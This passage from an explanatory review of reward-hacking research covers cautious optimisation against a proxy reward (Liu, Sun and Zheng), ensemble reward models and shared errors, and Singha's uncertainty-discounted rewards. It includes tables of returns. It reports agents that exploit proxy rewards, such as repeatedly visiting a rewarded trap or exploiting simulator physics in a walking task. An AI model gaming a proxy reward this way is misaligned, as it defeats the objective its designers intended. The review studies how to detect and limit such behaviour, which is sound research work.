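In each round, the algorithm estimates the proxy gain and χ², then updates the policy to raise the objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng ran it in the same five environments, but with different scales and settings. Their main baseline is Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and the experiments don't include an agent trained on the proxy alone. The table gives average true returns, in thousands for the diabetes environment.

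| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst reward | Worst feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | – |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | – |
| Tomato garden | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | – |

The extra caution raised the true return in two environments and lowered it in three. It raised the return under the worst reward much more, from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic and from about −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic simulator. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so even the improved returns don't guarantee that the agent beats it. All five agents trained against the worst reward did beat the reference policy on the true reward, which suggests that the worst reward is far harsher than the true one.

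"Worst" here describes the reward function, and the return is still averaged over outcomes. The figures also exclude runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the correlation does not limit the error. In the traffic experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent about 0.04% of its time in such situations, and the new method spent none.

In the version with feature weights, caution about the weights doesn't protect against a harm that isn't among the features. In the pandemic simulator, this version scored 0.65 under the worst weights on the proxy's own features, well above the reference policy. When the features also included political cost, which the proxy leaves out, its score under the worst weights fell to −0.17.

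Both methods need a value for r, and a bad choice can greatly reduce the true return. In traffic, the new method's true return was −750 with r = 0.3, but −1,428 with r = 0.1 and −1,337 with r = 0.9, both worse than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute poor results at low values of r to excessive caution. But a very cautious agent could match the reference policy by copying it, so errors in training or in the estimate of χ² probably contributed too.

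### Ensembles and shared errors

A simpler way to be cautious about the reward is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, a low quantile, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This can catch a harm that CVaR misses. If four models score a disaster as 11 and the fifth scores it as −500, using the lowest score gives the disaster −500.

Taking the lowest score fails when the models share the error. Suppose five models each have errors with an SD of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Each error then combines a shared part with an SD of 0.89 and a separate part with an SD of 0.45. Taking the lowest score lowers every option's score by about 0.52 on average, which doesn't favour any option, and it leaves the shared part of the error unchanged. Because the models agree closely even when they are all wrong, their disagreement gives little warning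 of the shared error.

In Liu, Sun and Zheng's chatbot experiment, an ensemble reached the highest proxy return of all the methods, −0.17, but a true return of only 16.12. The reference policy had a true return of 15.97, and the two methods based on correlation reached 16.32 and 16.51. They conclude that an ensemble alone isn't enough, though one experiment with one ensemble method can't settle that.

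Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement between people. The agent gives each action the score

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)},$$

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is their SD, and σ_h is the SD of the rewards from three simulated annotators. The constants λ, a and b set the strength of the discount. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest score, and sometimes it explores at random.

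The main test is a grid where the proxy gives 10 points for reaching a goal and 4 for standing on a trap, while the true objective penalises standing on the trap. The risk-neutral baseline is an ordinary agent that learns from the proxy alone.

| Agent | Proxy return | True return | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.8 | −19.8 | 16.2 |
| Ensemble without the discount | 42.1 | −27.7 | 14.5 |
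| Ensemble with the discount | 9.1 | −4.0 | about 0 |

The proxy consistently overestimates the trap's value, so an agent maximising CVaR would have had no reason to avoid it. Discounting removed the trap from the top of the agent's ranking and raised the true return, though not above zero. Singha reports that the gap between proxy and true return fell from 77.6 to 3.2, but the returns in the table imply that it fell to 13.1, which is still a large improvement.

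On a bigger grid, the discount cut trap visits by 94% compared with a standard deep-learning agent. But the cautious agent's average proxy return there was only 1.23, which suggests that it seldom reached the goal either.

The simulated annotators made the problem easier because they were designed to disagree about the trap. One judged it roughly correctly, one consistently overrated it, and one gave it erratic rewards. When Singha tested each kind of disagreement separately, the agent visited the trap about four times using only the ensemble's disagreement and about nine times using only the annotators'. Singha suggests that the ensemble sometimes agrees on a wrong value. If the annotators had agreed on that value too, the discount would have disappeared.

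The formula also makes a harmful action look better when its value is uncertain, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. With a denominator of 5, an action worth −10 scores −2 and beats one that is certain to be worth −5. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when μ is positive. The method therefore suits a grid where the danger is an attractive trap, but not a choice between several harms.

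In a simulated walking task, ordinary agents reached proxy returns of about 350, apparently by exploiting the simulator's physics, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a separate agent, trained with a penalty for jerky movement, averaged 108. But the experiment doesn't measure true return directly, and an agent that walked badly could also score 110.
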